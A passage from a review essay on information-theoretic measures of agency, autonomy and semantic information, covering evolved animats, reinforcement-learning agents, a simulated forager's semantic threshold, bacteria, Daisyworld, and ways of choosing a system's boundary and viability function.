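Along a path, an animat gets only some of its possible sensor readings. For the interventional version of Aut, Albantakis instead set the network to every possible state equally often. These scores varied considerably within each condition, although animats that evolved with changing meanings still tended to score higher. The interventional and observed scores had a correlation of 0.70, most of which must come from the difference between conditions, because observed Aut hardly varies within each condition.

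This supports the view that structure matters, but it is also compatible with equating agency with behaviour. If two networks respond alike to the readings on the path but differently to others, the intervention has partly revealed behaviour that the task never required.

Albantakis also measured how far an animat's hidden units cause its actions. For each action, she looked for the earlier states of the sensors and hidden units that brought it about, using interventions, and divided the causal strength among the units. If a motor turns on only when one sensor and one hidden unit are both on, and both are, each gets half. If the motor simply copies a sensor, the hidden share is 0. This share varied widely within every condition and correlated with none of the other autonomy measures, as three of her animats illustrate:

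| Animat | Interventional Aut | $\Phi$ | Hidden units' share in causing actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved with two symbols of changing meaning | high | high | high |
| Evolved with fixed meanings | low | 0 | high |
| Also evolved with fixed meanings | intermediate | intermediate | low |

No single ranking by autonomy fits all three columns. An animat's internal units can cause most of its actions without being integrated, or be integrated while contributing little to its actions. $\Phi$ also showed no clear correlation with transfer entropy or non-trivial closure, although all three relate to independence from the environment. One reason is that two unconnected modules can be as informationally closed as a single integrated system.

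Albantakis concludes that systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. Her results show that several internal properties differ between equally successful systems, but whether any of these properties is autonomy depends on the definition. She prefers interventional measures on the grounds that autonomy should depend on a system's mechanisms, but whether it should is the point in dispute.

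The experiment is also limited because four hidden units leave little room for internal complexity. The gates are deterministic, so the experiment cannot show how noise affects the measures. Sensor readings are an imperfect stand-in for the environment because an animat's movements partly determine what it senses next. Aut therefore counts some of the animat's own influence as the environment's, as it did with the beaver's flood.

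The 97 animats used different strategies and finished the paths at different speeds, and two of the 16 animats in the four-symbol condition had no working symbol sensor. Some of the variation in the hidden units' share therefore reflects differences in the animats' behavior.

### Splitting the influence into parts

In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) applied Aut and Aut* to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. They wanted to distinguish agents that perform equally well but rely to different degrees on what they currently observe. To do this, they used Williams and Beer's partial information decomposition, which splits information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Once one part has a value, the others follow by subtraction.

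Several definitions compete to supply that value. Ingel and colleagues mainly used one that Bertschinger and others had proposed for unique information:

$$U = \min_{Q} I_Q(X_{t+1};X_t|Y_t)$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all joint distributions that preserve the observed relationships between the system's present and next states and between the environment's present state and the system's next state. $Q$ may change how the system and environment combine, so taking the minimum removes whatever depends on the combination and leaves the system's unique information.

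The earlier system has an even chance of copying the environment's random bit or keeping its own. The two bits predict the next state equally well, so there is a $Q$ in which they are always identical. Under that $Q$, the system's bit adds no information about the next state beyond the environment's bit, so $U$ is 0. By this definition, the system contributes nothing of its own, even though it keeps its own bit half the time.

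Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, avoid the minimisation by intervening. They set the system and environment to every combination of states equally often, and define synergy as the information that both give together minus what each gives alone. Because the two are independent under this intervention, the definition leaves no redundancy. The same system then divides quite differently:

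| Definition | Unique to system | Unique to environment | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum over $Q$ | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Intervention | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.12 |

Both rows add up to 0.5 bits, the total information about the next state, so the definitions differ only in how they divide that total.

In Yang and colleagues' tests on cellular automata, observed mutual information changed with the starting conditions, while their measure did not. The disadvantage of their definition is that it sets the agent and its surroundings independently, which destroys the information they share through the agent's memory of those surroundings.

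### Agents in training

The first agent in Ingel and colleagues' study moves around a 5 by 5 grid. Food appears in the corners and may vanish before the agent arrives. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the food and loses 1 for every move. It has no memory, so Ingel and colleagues defined its internal state as the corners it was heading for.

As the agent learned, the redundancy between this state and the food's location rose. When the food had only a 4% chance of vanishing per step, the best policy was always to chase it, and the agent's unique information ended at 0. By then its target carried no information beyond the food's location. The paper reports that the autonomy measures decreased in this experiment, though its discussion describes a rise during most of the training and a decrease near the end. Either way, an agent that always pursues its food ends up with no unique information,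 so unique information can't be a measure of goal-directedness.

The second agent has to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols (2, 1, 1). Each pass through the pattern is hidden with probability $h$, and the agent then sees only zeros. An agent that always answers 1 is right two-thirds of the time. To do better during hidden passes, the agent has to use its memory, a recurrent network of 32 units.

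Ingel and colleagues trained 30 agents at each of 11 values of $h$ from 0 to 1. Aut made up a small part of the information about the memory's next state when passes were rarely hidden, and most of it when they were mostly hidden. This increase in share agrees with Albantakis's finding that Aut increases when a task requires memory. Measured in bits, however, Aut fell as $h$ rose. Its share grew because the total information fell faster.

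They then changed the environment to see whether the decomposition could predict how an agent would cope. In one test, 20% of the visible symbols were wrong. The system's unique information, measured without these errors, correlated with success in the test, more strongly at high values of $h$. This makes sense because an agent that relies on memory can ignore a wrong symbol. In a second test, the pattern changed to 2, 2, 2. Most agents copied the new pattern when they could see it and went back to the old one when they couldn't, and the decomposition showed no interesting relationship with success.

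The first test is nearly the right one for this dispute because it checks whether an internal quantity predicts behaviour in new conditions. But the correlation covers agents at all stages of training. Badly trained agents would do poorly whether or not their symbols were wrong, so some of the correlation may only reflect how much each agent had learned. Comparing agents that were equally successful before the test would be more informative.

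The estimates are also rough. Ingel and colleagues sorted memory values into 15 ranges and recorded 600 steps per measurement. With six environment states, there are up to 1,350 combinations of present memory, next memory and environment. If an agent visits many of them, 600 steps are too few, and this method tends to overestimate mutual information. The team used ranges because no convenient method existed for continuous variables, but *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) has since proposed one.

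### Larger trained networks

Later studies have applied related measures to larger networks, using an extension of the decomposition that tracks information from several parts of a system to their later states. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) used it to measure causal emergence, the information about a network's future that is in its state as a whole but not in its parts. They trained agents in six environments, from balancing a pole to surviving in a simplified version of Minecraft. Causal emergence in the first 20% of training predicted the final reward better than any single standard measure of the network's activity. All the standard measures together did better than causal emergence in four environments and worse in one. Pigozzi and Levin don't claim that emergence causes learning. Their results also don't apply to agents that earn the same reward,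 because they predict differences in reward.

*Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (Pae, 2026) tested how much of such a score comes from learning. The agents had a fast component for perception and a slow recurrent one that accumulated history. In the slow component, untrained agents averaged 2.98 and trained agents 1.42, so the recurrent architecture produces a high score before the agent has learned anything. Training lowered the total but raised one part of it, the information that the whole gives about its own future, from -0.51 to 0.12 (the method allows negative values). The total alone would have ranked the untrained agents as more integrated.

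*Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (Langer, van Oostrum and Ay, 2026) also compares four ways of measuring integration, using simulated agents that learn to predict what they will sense and try to avoid touching walls. The study trained 1,000 agents for each of three network sizes. The four measures agreed only partly. By some of them, agents that predicted better tended to have more integrated information, especially in the largest networks. But how well agents predicted had almost no correlation with how well they avoided walls (at most 0.11 in absolute value). An agent that predicts better may therefore have more integrated information without being better at its task.

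Damaging the parts of a system that an internal measure singles out gives stronger evidence that the measure matters. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, ranked the components of language models by how synergistic their interactions were. They then added noise to the most synergistic quarter, to random components or to highly redundant ones. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell most when the noise was in the synergistic components and least when it was in the redundant ones. Synergy was concentrated in the middle layers, a pattern that was absent early in training and emerged as the model learned. These results do not contradict Pae, who measured the size of a total, whereas this study measured where synergy is located. The study does not show that the models are agents, but it shows how to test whether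 behaviour depends on what a measure picks out.

### An experiment on equal performers

A better test would compare agents that score the same and differ inside by design. Such agents are not hard to produce. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) reports training recurrent networks on a two-bit memory task, with and without an added objective of minimising mutual information. All 20 runs succeeded in both cases. For a measure of agency, the experiment could go as follows:

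1. Train or evolve pairs of networks with the same number of units and the same score, choosing the pairs so that one network has much higher interventional Aut, $\Phi$ or hidden-unit share than the other.
2. Record in advance which network each measure predicts will cope better with a disturbance.
3. Change the meaning of the symbols halfway through a trial, add errors to the sensors, disable a hidden unit, or train both networks on a new task.
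4. Check whether any measure predicts the results better than the original score and the observed version of Aut do.

The disturbances need to be harder than Albantakis's two new paths, which all 97 animats completed. The networks being compared should also have the same number of units, because a larger network may survive damage simply by having spare units.

If interventional Aut or $\Phi$ predicted which network copes better with a disturbance, even someone who cares only about behaviour would have a reason to examine the networks' internal workings. Intervening would add nothing to the prediction if observed Aut worked equally well. The results might also differ between disturbances, as they did for Ingel and colleagues, which would suggest that the measures capture several abilities rather than one property called agency.

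The experiment could not settle the case of a network and its exact unrolled copy, because no change in the environment could distinguish them while the copy runs. Damage, internal noise or further learning might distinguish them. But even if the copy proved more robust, someone who thinks an agent must be a single integrated thing would still say the copy is not an agent.

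## Does viability-based information hold up in models of survival?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure avoids the dispute about wiring because it depends only on how well a system survives after someone scrambles its information. But they demonstrated it on an agent that could occupy only five locations. Later researchers have tried to apply it to foragers, bacteria, cancer cells and a whole planet, and had to simplify the calculation each time.

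### A forager with a noisy sensor

Sowinski and colleagues simulated a forager in a square where units of food appear at random places and later vanish. The forager burns fuel at a constant rate, refills a tenth of its tank with each unit it eats, and dies when the tank is empty. It senses food within a radius $R$ and eats whatever comes within a smaller radius $r$. In the main runs, $R$ is four times $r$, the square is 100 times as wide as $r$, and there are about 1,000 units of food.

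At each moment the forager follows three rules:

1. If it senses no food, it carries straight on.
2. When food comes within range, it turns towards the nearest unit.
3. It then keeps that heading until it eats something, and only afterwards looks for a new target.

To scramble the forager's information, Sowinski and colleagues made it misjudge the direction of its food. At noise level $\nu$, the error is equally likely to be any angle up to $\pi\nu$ on either side. A forager that knew nothing would choose from all $2\pi$ radians, and this one chooses from a range of $2\pi\nu$, so each detection gives it

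$$T = \log_2\frac{2\pi}{2\pi\nu} = \log_2\frac{1}{\nu} \text{ bits}$$

This is 0 bits when $\nu$ is 1 and 1 bit when $\nu$ is 0.5. A perfect sensor provides infinitely many bits, because specifying an exact direction takes infinitely many decimal places.

The viability function was the forager's expected lifetime. Sowinski and colleagues simulated 10,000 foragers, each starting with half a tank, at each of 200 noise levels. At low noise, lifetimes stayed on a plateau of about 750 time steps on average, 15 times as long as a full tank lasts without food. Beyond a critical noise level, which they call the semantic threshold, the expected lifetime fell steeply. A completely blind forager still runs into some food by accident, but by their formula, which the simulations matched, it lasts only 0.83 times as long as a full tank would without food.

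### Deriving the threshold

The position of the threshold follows from geometry. Suppose the food is at the edge of the forager's range, at distance $R$, and the forager's heading is wrong by an angle $\theta$. Its straight path then passes the food at a distance of $R\sin\theta$, and it eats the food only if this is no more than $r$. The largest possible error is $\pi\nu$, so the forager never misses as long as $\sin(\pi\nu) \le r/R$. The critical noise level and the threshold are therefore

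$$\nu_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{R}, \qquad T_c = \log_2\frac{\pi}{\arcsin(r/R)}$$

If $r/R$ is 0.5, the arcsine is $\pi/6$ and the threshold is $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits. The threshold rises to 3.64 bits at the ratio of 0.25 used in the main runs, and to 4.97 bits at 0.1, because a forager that senses food from further away has to aim more accurately to reach it.

The same geometry explains the steep fall. Above the critical noise level, the forager reaches food at the edge of its range with probability $\nu_c/\nu$, which equals $2^{T-T_c}$. Each extra bit therefore doubles its chance until it can no longer miss. With $r/R$ at 0.25:

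| Bits per detection | Largest error | Chance of reaching food at the edge of range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180° | 8% |
| 1 | 90° | 16% |
| 2 | 45° | 32% |
| 3 | 22.5° | 64% |
| 3.64 | 14.5° | 100% |
| 5 | 5.6° | 100% |

Sowinski and colleagues introduced viability per bit, $dV/dT$, to describe this pattern. In their simulations it is low for very noisy sensors, peaks near the threshold and drops again on the plateau. Viability per bit gives the benefit of the next bit, whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert's multiplier divides the total benefit by the total number of bits. The low values for very noisy sensors suggest that a creature with such a sensor would gain little from a slightly better one, which matters for how these sensors could have evolved.

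### Speeds and search strategies

The threshold formula does not include the forager's speed, its fuel consumption or the density of food. Sowinski and colleagues checked this by running the forager at six speeds. Slower foragers died sooner, but the threshold stayed the same. It also stayed the same when they replaced the average lifetime with other points in the distribution of lifetimes, such as the median.

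They then compared four search strategies. One forager goes straight while it has no target, and another wanders at random. A third also wanders at random, but when well fed it moves faster and ignores food. The fourth draws its speed from a distribution that occasionally gives very high values. The straight-line forager lived longest and the fourth had the shortest life, but their thresholds matched.

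These checks are less demanding than they look. The four strategies differ mainly in what a forager does without a target, and all lock on to food in the same way. The threshold comes from locking on, so we would expect it to be the same for all four. The checks also don't vary $r/R$, the only quantity in the formula.

The formula also depends on the forager looking only once per target. If it could look again halfway, it could correct its course, so a less accurate first look would be enough.

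The formula also doesn't account for whether missing food is dangerous. A blind forager that moves fast enough finds so much food by accident that it lives indefinitely. Scrambling then doesn't reduce its survival, so its semantic information is 0 by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, yet the formula still gives 3.64 bits. Sowinski and colleagues chose speeds below this limit, where food is scarce enough for information to matter.

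### One noise level in place of every grouping

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition requires a search over all the ways of grouping the environment's states. To count them, let $B_n$ be the number of ways to group $n$ states, and add one more state. If $k$ of the existing states are not in its group, there are $B_k$ ways to group those, so

$$B_{n+1} = \sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}B_k$$

Starting from $B_0 = 1$, this gives 52 groupings for 5 states, 115,975 for 10 and about 52 trillion for 20. For the five-location agent, one can try all 52.

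Each grouping also needs its own simulations. The forager runs took about 8,000 hours of processor time for 200 noise levels, or 40 hours per level. At that rate, one processor would need about 530 years to test the 115,975 groupings of ten states, and a square with 1,000 units of food has far more than ten states. Sowinski and colleagues therefore kept only the direction of the nearest food and varied only the noise level. They consider this reduction an important result in itself because it shows how to apply the theory to a model with many variables.

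But the result is not quite the quantity that Kolchinsky and Wolpert defined, because their definition requires viability to stay exactly the same, and on the plateau it doesn't. A forager that aims $10°$ wide of food at a distance of $4r$ travels $3.22r$ before eating, instead of $3r$. Any error lengthens the journey, so the lifetime is unchanged only when the noise is 0, which requires infinitely many bits. By Sowinski and colleagues' bound, the loss at the threshold is at most about 4%. Limiting it to 1% would take up to about 4.5 bits, and limiting it to 0.1% up to about 6.1. The threshold is less arbitrary than a chosen tolerance, because it marks the point where the forager starts to miss food, but it is still an addition to the definition.

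The type of scrambling also affects how much information the forager needs. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's procedure would group directions into sectors, and the forager would head in a random direction within the correct sector. Its error could be as large as the sector's width, so it would need sectors no wider than 14.5° to be sure of reaching food at the edge of its range. That takes 25 sectors, or 4.64 bits, one bit more than with noise.

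Other ways of scrambling would need fewer bits than the noise does. Food at a distance of $2r$ requires only 2.58 bits, so a sensor that became less accurate as the food got closer would also never miss and would use less information on average. The minimum over all possible interventions could therefore be well below 3.64 bits.

Finally, a forager with 0 bits in this calculation still responds to food. Even at the highest noise level, it turns when food comes within range, but Sowinski and colleagues count only information about the food's direction. Their experiment shows convincingly that precision beyond a certain point is useless to this forager, but the 3.64-bit threshold is for one kind of damage to one channel.

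### Bacteria and synthetic cells

Brand and colleagues criticise the forager model as oversimplified because the forager always knows exactly where the nearest food is. Their simulated bacterium has a more realistic sensor, which only counts nearby nutrients and doesn't detect their direction. Their results agree with the forager model in rich surroundings, where survival levels off once the bacterium takes in enough information. But in the poorest surroundings, survival rises almost linearly with transfer entropy without levelling off, so the amount of semantic information depends directly on their choice to allow a 10% loss of viability.

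Brand and colleagues also had to simplify the environment. Nutrients can lie in any of 100 cells, which gives at least $2^{100}$ arrangements, far too many to sample in 20,000 runs, so they treated each arrangement as a mixture of single positions. Even then, the estimate for a dead bacterium, which should share no information with its surroundings, was above 0 and shrank only as they added runs. They also described the bacterium by its position alone, leaving out its heading and its last count, so information that it had already acted on may count as new at the next step.

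Their relaxed definition rules out a drop in viability but allows a rise. As a side effect, if a bacterium's senses mislead it, blinding it would pass the test, so its semantic information would be 0 under the relaxed definition but above 0 under the original.

Ruzzante, Del Moro and colleagues applied the theory before either group, in *Synthetic cells extract semantic information from their environment* (2023). Brand and colleagues object that this study leaves out the exchange of information over time and uses a very simple model built for the purpose. Deppe, Jorswieck and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems*, summarise a talk by Maurizio Magarini, who worked on both studies. The synthetic-cell models use negative entropy as the viability function, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggested. Magarini concluded from the bacterium that the best survival does not require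 the most mutual information, and that viability is more closely related to transfer entropy.

### A drug that carries no message

In *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory*, the system is a cancer cell, and the aim is to destroy its viability. If $C$ is the average number of drug particles that the cell absorbs within 20 milliseconds, its viability is

$$V = \frac{1}{1+(C/0.05)^{10}}$$

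The semantic information is the smallest channel capacity at which viability is within 0.01 of its minimum. The study varied five properties of the treatment one at a time, including how fast a source releases the drug and how fast the drug decays. The semantic information was nearly the same in all five cases, between 2.07 and 2.14 bits per second.

That agreement follows from the equations. Channel capacity in this model depends on the probability that the cell absorbs no particles, which is about $e^{-C}$, and viability also depends on $C$. An average of about 0.08 absorbed particles therefore corresponds to about 2.07 bits per second, whichever property produced it, so the threshold in bits is equivalent to a threshold in the average number of particles absorbed.

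Knowing the dose is useful, since raising the release rate from 2,909 to 4,000 particles per second lowers the cell's viability by only 0.01 and largely wastes the extra drug. But the particles kill the cell by entering it, and the cell doesn't use them as a source of information. Changing the release rate changes both the correlation and the amount of poison, whereas a scramble should change only the correlation. This application therefore assigns a precise number of semantic bits to a system in which information plays no role in survival.

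### Daisies on another planet

Members of the group behind the forager model later studied Daisyworld, Watson and Lovelock's 1983 model of a planet with black and white daisies. The black daisies warm the planet by absorbing light, and the white ones cool it by reflecting light. Together they keep the temperature suitable for daisies as their star brightens. In *Exo-Daisy World*, Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) made the star flicker randomly. They treated the areas covered by the two kinds of daisies as the system and the temperature and starlight as the environment, and they measured viability by the share of the habitable area that daisies covered.

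They left out the scrambling because trying all the interventions is computationally infeasible for all but the smallest systems. Instead, they plotted viability against the mutual information between daisies and environment over many simulations. Viability rose sharply at about 2.5 bits and again at about 3.5. These values depend on how finely the variables are divided into ranges, and the division used here allowed at most 4.64 bits. They suggest that a biosphere may need the higher amount to establish itself and the lower one to persist. Because they had not done the full analysis, they don't claim a strict semantic threshold when presenting the results, though their discussion does describe one.

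Viability and mutual information would rise together in a plot of this kind even if the daisies needed no information, because the covered area on a dead planet is always 0, and a constant shares no information with any other variable. Only scrambling the correlation could show whether its absence kills the daisies or results from their death.

The simulations show that living daisies weaken the link between starlight and temperature, as one would expect if they regulate the planet's temperature. This result rests on an intervention, because Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank also simulated the planet without daisies. They hope that such measures will help astronomers recognise inhabited planets, and Bartlett and colleagues also discuss informational signs of life beyond Earth. But astronomers can't intervene on a distant planet, so they would have to rely on correlations.

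### The same information with opposite results

In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (October 2026) proved that successful regulation requires some information when disturbances are unpredictable, call for different responses and have no other route to the output. Such information does not guarantee success. For a simple task with a sensor, an internal channel and an actuator, they constructed controllers with identical information profiles, only some of which succeed.

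Similarly, only the value of semantic information distinguishes the two versions of the five-location agent, one that seeks its food and one that avoids it. Both pairs give good reason not to measure agency by the amount of semantic information alone.

LuValle and colleagues also use an intervention that takes much less computation. They run a simulation twice, flipping one bit in the second run, and check whether a chosen cell ends up different. In a deterministic system, the information from the flip to that cell is exactly 1 bit if the cell differs and 0 if it doesn't, so there are no probabilities to estimate. They applied this method to 2,000 pairs of cellular automaton rules, with one rule for the agent and one for the environment. The method fails in noisy systems. If a random bit scrambles the output completely, no information gets through, but two runs that reuse the same random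 bit will still differ.

This method shows whether a disturbance gets through, but not whether survival depends on it, and LuValle and colleagues leave tests of viability to future work. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) studies survival directly by geometrically partitioning survival outcomes in systems of one or more agents. A map of which states lead to survival might reduce the number of simulations that scrambling requires, but researchers would still have to search the groupings.

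### What would count against the measure

The claim that the definition identifies the information a system relies on to survive could be false. The simplest test is to change $R$ in the forager model and see whether the threshold moves. If the geometric explanation is right, the plateau should end at 2.58 bits when $R = 2r$ and at 4.97 bits when $R = 10r$, instead of at 3.64 bits as it does when $R = 4r$. If it still ended at 3.64 bits, the explanation would be wrong.

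One could also scramble the same forager's information in several ways, with noise, with sectors and with errors that depend on distance, and compare the fewest bits it needs in each case to live equally long. If every new kind of scrambling lowered that number substantially, the published thresholds would depend more on the researcher's choice of intervention than on the forager.

Evolution offers a more independent test. Suppose the sensor's accuracy can mutate and each bit uses some fuel. Because the viability gained from each extra bit drops so sharply beyond the threshold, foragers should evolve to be close to it whether a bit uses a little fuel or a lot. If they kept spending fuel on accuracy far beyond the threshold, the supposedly meaningless bits would be useful in some way that the scrambling had not revealed.

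The measure would also be flawed if it regularly assigned semantic information to systems that don't use any. It does so for the cancer cell, but that error comes from an intervention that changes the dose as well as the correlation. If an intervention scrambled only the correlation and something like a rock still got a high score, that would be much stronger evidence against the measure.

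## Who decides the boundary, the timescale and what counts as survival?

A rock gets a low score for semantic information only after researchers choose its boundary, a timescale, a set of starting conditions and a definition of survival. If other choices could make the same rock count as an agent, then perhaps researchers attribute agency to systems rather than discover it. Whether they do depends on how many of these choices the system's dynamics could determine.

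### Whose viability is it?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist, not the system, supplies the viability function. They had criticised utility functions for the same thing, but they give three reasons why viability is different. First, a viability function must have a value for any physical system, whether a rock, a human, a city or a galaxy, while a utility function usually fits only one kind of situation. Second, continued existence is almost always necessary for doing well at anything else, so viability captures a minimal part of nearly every utility function. Third, one might eventually derive the viability function from the dynamics, by mapping the states in which the system and its environment tend to settle.

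Sowinski and colleagues call viability endogenous, meaning that it comes from within, and contrast it with utility functions imposed from outside. But they also call expected lifetime "an obvious choice" among several ways to measure viability, so someone still has to choose the measure. Once someone has chosen expected lifetime, the forager's fuel consumption and the food supply determine its value, but nothing in the forager selects expected lifetime over, say, the number of meals it eats. Utility works the same way. If we assign the forager 1 point per meal, its movements and surroundings determine its score. Viability is therefore no more endogenous than utility.

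Kolchinsky and Wolpert's reasons are better but don't settle the matter. A measure can apply to every system without describing its goal, as average temperature does for rocks, cities and galaxies. Mapping where a system's dynamics settle can't identify survival by itself, because the state every organism eventually settles into is death. Their remaining reason is that nearly all goals require continued existence, and the way to test that claim is to look at systems that succeed by ceasing to exist.

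### Salmon and programs that halt

A Pacific salmon swims from the ocean to the river where it hatched, spawns once and dies. Suppose a salmon that couldn't find its river would stay at sea and live another year. Scrambling its information about the way home would then lengthen its life, so this information has negative viability value, like that of the mutant bacterium that swims away from food. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's interpretation, the salmon misrepresents its world, even though it finds the right river.

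The value becomes positive if the system is a whole population and the timescale covers several generations, because salmon that get lost leave no offspring. Both calculations are correct. People usually justify choosing the population by saying that salmon exist to reproduce, but viability was meant to make such assumptions unnecessary.

The result can also change while the system and the timescale stay the same. Imagine a program that looks for an item in one of eight boxes and has a note of the right box. At each step it opens a box, starting with the one in the note, and stores that box's number. When it finds the item, it clears its memory and halts. After one step, every copy with a correct note has halted in the same state. If we scramble the notes, one copy in eight halts, and the others are still running with one of eight numbers in memory. Their entropy is

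$$H\!\left(\tfrac18\right) + \tfrac78\log_2 8 \approx 3.17 \text{ bits}$$

where $H(\tfrac18)$ is the uncertainty about whether a copy has halted. Two reasonable viability functions then disagree about the note:

| Viability function | Correct note | Scrambled note | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | 0 bits | -3.17 bits | +3.17 bits |
| Probability of still running | 0 | 0.875 | -0.875 |

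Negative entropy gives the more sensible result here, but only by luck, because it would give the same result if a correct note made the program crash and wipe its memory.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert allowed for exceptions by writing "almost always". Their claim also holds for both examples until the moment of success, because a salmon that dies at sea never spawns and a program that crashes never finishes. One could therefore end the timescale at that moment, but finding it requires knowing what the system is trying to do.

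### Searching for the conditions that matter most

The other choices are the boundary, the timescale and the starting distribution, and here Kolchinsky and Wolpert's suggested search for agents could replace the scientist's judgement. For the starting distribution, with the boundary and the timescale fixed, it means finding

$$p^\star(x_0,y_0) = \arg\max_{q}\; \Delta V(q)$$

where $q$ ranges over all starting distributions. They describe the result as the distribution for which the system is informationally "best fit", and leave the search itself to future work.

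In the five-location example, food was equally likely to be in any location, and a full scramble starved roughly a quarter of the agents. If food appeared only at the two ends, a full scramble would starve half of them, roughly doubling the viability value. Such a search would therefore favour the conditions in which ignorance is most dangerous, even if the agent never meets them. The result would measure how much the agent could gain from information, rather than how much it gains in its actual environment.

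The outcome also depends on which quantity one maximises. If food appeared equally often at the left end, in the middle and at the right end, the agent would need 1.58 semantic bits, compared with 1 bit when food appears only at the ends, but 44% of scrambled agents would starve instead of 50%. Maximising the number of bits would therefore favour three food locations, while maximising their value would favour two.

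Finding a boundary is harder. Each of $n$ variables can belong to either the system or the environment, and neither side may be empty, so there are $2^n-2$ possible boundaries, as *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out. For a glider on a 20 by 20 grid in the Game of Life, that is about $2.6\times10^{120}$. No fixed boundary fits the glider for long, because after 12 steps it has completely left its original 3 by 3 square. Kolchinsky and Wolpert assume a fixed boundary, but they suggest studying boundaries that change over time, for example in growing systems.

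### Individuals as good predictors of themselves

Krakauer and colleagues search for boundaries without a viability function. They define an individual as whatever carries information from its own past into its future. They want a procedure that visitors to another planet could use with little idea of what life there looks like, and that could also recognise an ant colony or a culture as an individual.

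In the published 2020 version, Krakauer and colleagues distinguish organismal, colonial and driven individuality. Organismal individuality corresponds to Aut* and colonial individuality to Aut, while driven individuals depend most on their environment. In the 2014 version, the group expected organisms to score high on Aut and colonies to score high on non-trivial closure. The formulas were the same in both versions, so matching each one to a kind of individual required a further judgement.

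Their procedure for finding a boundary starts with a candidate system $X$ and moves one variable $Z$ at a time from the environment into it. If autonomy rises and the transfer entropy from the environment falls, $Z$ probably belongs to the individual. Applying the chain rule for mutual information to the enlarged system gives

$$\text{Aut}^*_{\text{new}} = \text{Aut}^* + I(Z_{t+1};X_t|X_{t+1}) + I(X_{t+1},Z_{t+1};Z_t|X_t)$$

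Neither added term can be negative, so Aut* never falls as the system grows, and Krakauer and colleagues show that the same holds for Aut. Maximizing autonomy alone would therefore group two unrelated clocks into one system, whose score is the sum of their separate scores. The condition on transfer entropy prevents this because neither clock receives information from the other that merging them would make internal.

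But the two conditions together still give some odd individuals. Suppose a weather vane copies the wind one step late, while the wind switches at random between two directions. On its own, the vane has an Aut* of 0 and receives 1 bit of transfer entropy per step. If we include the wind in the system, Aut* rises to 1 bit and the transfer entropy falls to 0, so by both conditions the vane and the wind together make a better individual than the vane alone.

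The glider causes a similar problem. Suppose it starts at a random position on the 20 by 20 grid, whose opposite edges join up. There are 1,600 combinations of position and shape, so Aut* can reach $\log_2 1600$, or 10.6 bits, but only for a set of cells that can locate the glider wherever it goes. Such a set has to be spread across the whole grid, so although its state predicts its own future very well, it doesn't separate the glider from its surroundings.

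Dividing the score by the size of the system removes the advantage that large systems get from size alone. Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, did this for a simulated ecosystem in which each species' fitness depends on the populations of the others. They ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations for each mutation rate and measured how well the past populations of a group of species predicted the group's future populations.

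| Mutation rate | Group size with the highest score per species |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 5 to 6 species |
| 0.04 | 3 species |
| 0.042 and 0.045 | 1 species |
| Above about 0.05 | None, because no stable populations formed |

The researchers did not program the simulation to select groups, so these results are good evidence that the scale of an individual can emerge from the dynamics. They did choose the species as the smallest unit and how to correct for size. A different correction could change the best group size, although Rajpal and colleagues report also finding groups with other measures of individuality, which take the environment into account.

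### The glider as a pattern in space and time

A glider moves from cell to cell, so a fixed set of cells can't follow it. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) therefore starts from patterns. A pattern specifies the values of particular cells at particular times, so a single pattern can describe a glider's whole path. Other methods identify structures at each moment and then match them from one moment to the next. This usually fails when two gliders collide, because it doesn't determine whether a glider that emerges is the first, the second or a new one.

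Most patterns are arbitrary collections of cells, so Biehl needs a criterion for those that count as entities. He proposes that every part of an entity should make the other parts more probable. To test this, one divides a pattern $x$ into parts $x_b$ in every possible way $\pi$ and takes the smallest result:

$$\text{CLI}(x) = \min_{\pi}\; \log_2\frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b\in\pi} p(x_b)}$$

CLI stands for complete local integration, and a pattern is an entity if its CLI is above 0.

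One of Biehl's test systems has two independent bits that never change. If each starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability, the pattern "the first bit is 1 now and 1 at the next step" has a probability of 1/2, while the product of its two parts' probabilities is 1/4. Its CLI is therefore 1 bit, and the persisting bit counts as an entity. The pattern "both bits are 1 now" has a probability of 1/4, the same as the product for its parts, so its CLI is 0 and it is not an entity. But if the first bit always starts as 1, all the probabilities for its pattern are 1, so its CLI is 0 and it stops being an entity, although it behaves as before. The criterion can therefore find boundaries only after someone has chosen a starting distribution.

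Biehl worked out these entities only for systems of two variables, because larger systems would require approximations. He also notes that soap bubbles meet the criterion, so being an entity isn't enough to make something an agent. An agent must also act, perceive and pursue goals, and he defines the first two.

An entity acts at time $t$ if it could have done otherwise, which here means that one can find a second entity, in another possible history, such that:

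1. both occupy the same cells at time $t$;
2. all other cells in the grid have the same values in both histories at time $t$;
3. the two entities differ at time $t+1$.

Whether a glider acts under this definition depends on which cells belong to it. If it consists only of its five live cells, a second entity in the same cells with the same surroundings would make the entire grid identical. The rules of the Game of Life would then produce the same future, so a lone glider never acts. If the glider also includes the dead cells in its nine-cell square, two gliders at different stages of their cycle can occupy the same square in an otherwise empty grid. Their next states differ, so the glider acts.

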